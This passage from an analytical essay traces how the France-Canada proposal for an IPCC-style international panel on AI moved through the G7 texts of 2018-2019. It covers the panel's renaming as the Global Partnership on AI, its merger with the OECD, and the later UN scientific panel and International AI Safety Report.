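The statement is only a few paragraphs long and begins with the benefits of AI, which France and Canada called "unprecedented". Promoting the technology was one of their aims from the start. They wanted a new body because, they said, governments needed to anticipate the effects of AI and coordinate their efforts "in order to encourage trust and promote the development of artificial intelligence".

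The study group was to become "a global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results", and for sharing best practices. Understanding and sharing research is close to the IPCC's work, but collecting best practices is more like what the OECD does for its members. The two governments also wanted the group to provide "analysis, foresight and coordination capabilities". The IPCC analyses research and compares possible futures, but it does not coordinate what governments do.

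The group's members would be "government experts", joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. In the IPCC, governments nominate authors, but those authors are mostly researchers, and companies have no seats. The phrase "government experts" could include scientists who work for the state, but the wording still makes officials the core of the group and outside scientists an addition. In its announcement that day, the Prime Minister's office listed experts from government, industry and civil society but left out scientists, probably through careless summarising, since the signed text includes them.

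France and Canada wrote that the group "must be able to work independently" to analyse "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" and identify the consequences of using AI. This clause shows the influence of the climate model most clearly. The IPCC's governing principles task it with assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic information", and the statement's wording may well come from them. Macron had also asked for independent expertise. The two governments did not specify from whom the group should be independent, which matters because its first members are government experts.

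A "small permanent structure" would support the group, but the signatories did not choose its location or budget. They left the group's scope and governance to the task force, which was to report by the end of the year. Other interested parties could join the task force, and the two governments would then share its results within the G7. The signatories thus postponed decisions on most of what makes the IPCC distinctive, including its rounds of review and line-by-line approval.

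Navdeep Bains, Canada's minister of innovation, science and economic development, and Frédérique Vidal, the French research minister, signed the text published by the Government of Canada. Vidal had opened the IPCC's session in Paris less than three months earlier, so she knew the model well, but the statement does not mention the IPCC.

One possible reason is diplomatic. Trump had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, and a comparison with the climate panel could have discouraged the United States from supporting a proposal that France and Canada meant to take to the G7. Another is that the Canadian side never thought of the group mainly as a counterpart to the climate panel. No known document confirms either reason. Macron went on using the comparison in his speeches, but the joint texts of December 2018 and May 2019 also leave it out.

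### The G7 leaders did not endorse the group

Two days after the Ottawa statement, the G7 leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). None of its twelve commitments mentions the study group. The closest is a promise to "facilitate multistakeholder dialogue" on how to advance AI innovation, to support trust, adoption and future policy discussions. Such a dialogue doesn't require a permanent body or a review of research.

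The leaders' priorities were also more commercial. Their first commitment pairs human-centric AI with "commercial adoption of AI", and another encourages small and medium-sized companies to use it. They repeated their innovation ministers' objections to data localisation and source-code disclosure, and added several promises about women's training and work. France and Canada had wanted AI to be "grounded in human rights", but the leaders mentioned human rights only as one of the problems that AI might help address.

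Negotiators usually prepare such texts well before a summit, so the Charlevoix text may have omitted the panel because of timing. But Canada chaired the meeting and could easily have added a sentence welcoming the proposal if all seven governments had wanted one. The Canadian government's press release of May 2019 listed the Charlevoix text as background to the panel, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that the G7 had backed the panel since 2018.

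### The mandate of December 2018

In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, given on 12 November at a United Nations forum on internet governance at UNESCO in Paris, Macron (2018) promised to use France's G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence", building on the work with Canada. He wanted civil society, leading scientists and innovators to take part. The OECD would help with innovation. UNESCO would help with ethics, because he thought a genuine IPCC for AI required ethical reflection. This widened the plan well beyond scientific assessment, although he also spoke of laying the basis for a "scientific network" in 2019.

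Trudeau and Mahjoubi presented the mandate in Montréal on 6 December. The study group's new names resembled the climate panel's. It became a "panel" in English and a *groupe international d'experts* in French, where the IPCC is a *groupe d'experts intergouvernemental*. Both new names used "international" where the IPCC's has "intergovernmental". Chivot, who opposed the plan, wrote in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* that France promoted the panel at the conference as "an IPCC of AI". Miailhe likewise described it as modelled on the IPCC in his article for the United Nations University.

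The mandate, however, dropped both the sentence about working independently and the small permanent structure. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel's mission is to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and it would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members". The two governments still wanted the panel to be a reference point for research results and to cover a wide range of subjects, from technical advances and economic change to geopolitics and cultural diversity. The mandate met the task force's year-end deadline and presumably drew on its work, but it does not mention the task force.

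| | IPCC | Statement of June 2018 | Mandate of December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Assess existing research | Analyse information on AI; share research and best practices | Analyse AI to guide policy and responsible adoption |
| Who does the work | Scientists, whom governments help to nominate | Government experts, joined by science, industry and civil society | Scientists, industry, civil society and governments |
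| When it reports | Cycles of five to seven years, plus special reports | Left open | When members ask |
| Independence | Scientists write; governments approve the summary | Group "must be able to work independently" | No such clause |
| Review of drafts | Successive rounds by experts and governments | Left open | Left open |
| Role in policy | Informs without prescribing | Anticipates effects and coordinates efforts | Guides policy development |

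Neither text includes line-by-line approval by governments. Without it, the AI panel could have been freer than the IPCC, since no delegate could have struck out a sentence. But its conclusions would also have been easier to ignore, because no government would have adopted them. The Montréal mandate provided no other way to commit governments to the conclusions.

### The design of May 2019

France and Canada supplied some of the missing details on 16 May 2019, the day after a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. They published two drafts for discussion: a declaration that participants would accept and a fact sheet on the organisation.

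The Government of Canada's fact sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the panel's planned structure. An annual high-level meeting would set its strategic direction. A steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year to oversee the panel. Working groups would take on separate topics, such as governance or innovation, and a secretariat would handle administration. The experts would meet once a year in a "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" to carry out the work plan and produce a report.

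This design fixed two weaknesses of the December mandate. The panel would produce an annual report without needing a member's request. Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" its conclusions, a looser version of the responsibility governments take on when they adopt an IPCC summary.

The drafts are less clear on independence. The Canadian copy of the fact sheet provides for an "independent Secretariat". The French government's copy, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, omits the word "independent". The difference may come from an editing slip or from two stages of the same draft. The word applies to the administrators, and neither version guarantees that the experts could work independently.

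The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates the panel further from the IPCC. It would require participants to accept ten shared values, among them human rights, innovation, transparency and the reduction of digital divides. One value covers democratic institutions, freedom of the press and the free market. The IPCC accepts governments of every kind, which is how it came to include nearly every country. A country such as China could hardly have signed this declaration in good faith, so the AI panel would have lacked one of the main producers of the technology it studied. The declaration notes that the values could conflict and that participants would have to set priorities, and it calls for a review of the whole arrangement within three years.

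Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest, according to the G7's *Chair's Summary*. The United States, Australia and Chile also attended the meeting but are not on the list. Apart from Canada and France, the United States is the only G7 country missing from it.

The two governments planned to launch the panel formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), however, the G7 leaders only "acknowledge" the initiative, alongside "other related initiatives". They call it the Global Partnership on AI and do not explain the new name. "Partnership" is a better word than "panel" for a body in which governments and companies work together, and it does not bring the IPCC to mind.

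### Can the same body assess AI and promote it?

An assessment is useful because its authors are free to report bad news. Suppose researchers found that AI tools for selecting job applicants discriminate, and that no known safeguard prevents it. An IPCC-style panel would report the finding and how certain it was, and leave the decision to governments. A body whose mission is to guide responsible adoption could also advise against the tools. But it would be under some pressure to look for conditions under which companies could keep using them, and readers would have reason to wonder whether it had played down the problem.

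The IPCC's member governments also influence which questions the scientists answer, but they settle the outline together, and the panel then reviews the whole field in each cycle. A government that dislikes a subject therefore cannot exclude it by not asking about it. Under the December mandate, a question that no member raised might never have received a report. This rule on requests gave governments more direct control over the work than the phrase "responsible adoption" did, so it was the greater departure from the climate model.

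France and Canada combined the two aims because they expected AI to bring growth and jobs, but thought people would accept it only if they trusted it. In this view, studying the risks was part of making adoption succeed. On the day he presented the mandate, Trudeau announced an AI investment meant to create more than 16,000 jobs. According to the Government of Canada, Bains said in May 2019 that the panel would ensure that all citizens shared in the economic and social benefits.

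The French government put more weight on expertise and on public control. Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, said in the French press release that "une expertise" was needed to watch over the responsible development of AI (Direction générale des Entreprises, *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale*, 2019). In the same sentence, the English release has "an international platform". Macron had told the UNESCO audience that he wanted neither an internet run by private companies nor one under state control, and that governments, companies and civil society should regulate it together. In October 2019 he applied the same reasoning to the partnership, saying it was "impossible to leave the floor to private players" or to governments that did not share common values (Science|Business, *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council*, 2019).

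These are good reasons for a forum, but weaker reasons for giving companies seats in a body that assesses their products, although without the companies the panel would have known less about those products. By November 2019, officials were discussing a plan that put a council including government ministers above four expert groups, one of which was to work on "innovation and commercialisation". Even then, Koichi Akaishi, a Japanese vice minister, said his government was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear".

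### From panel to partnership, and the panels of 2026

The American government, worried about regulation, objected that the partnership's approach would hamper innovation. It was the last G7 member to join, in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said his team had worked to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). He also wanted the partnership to act as a check on China. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the GPAI on 15 June 2020, with centres in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD. Under an agreement announced in New Delhi in July 2024, it merged with the OECD's own work on AI in a partnership of 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). The merged partnership keeps the GPAI name and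 has a ministerial council and support from OECD staff.

By late 2026 other bodies were doing the scientific assessment. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025 and later appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that they serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The panel produces an annual report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is closer to the independent worldwide expertise Macron asked for in 2018 than anything France and Canada built, but it has political limits. In February 2026 Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The International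 AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is narrower, covering the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.
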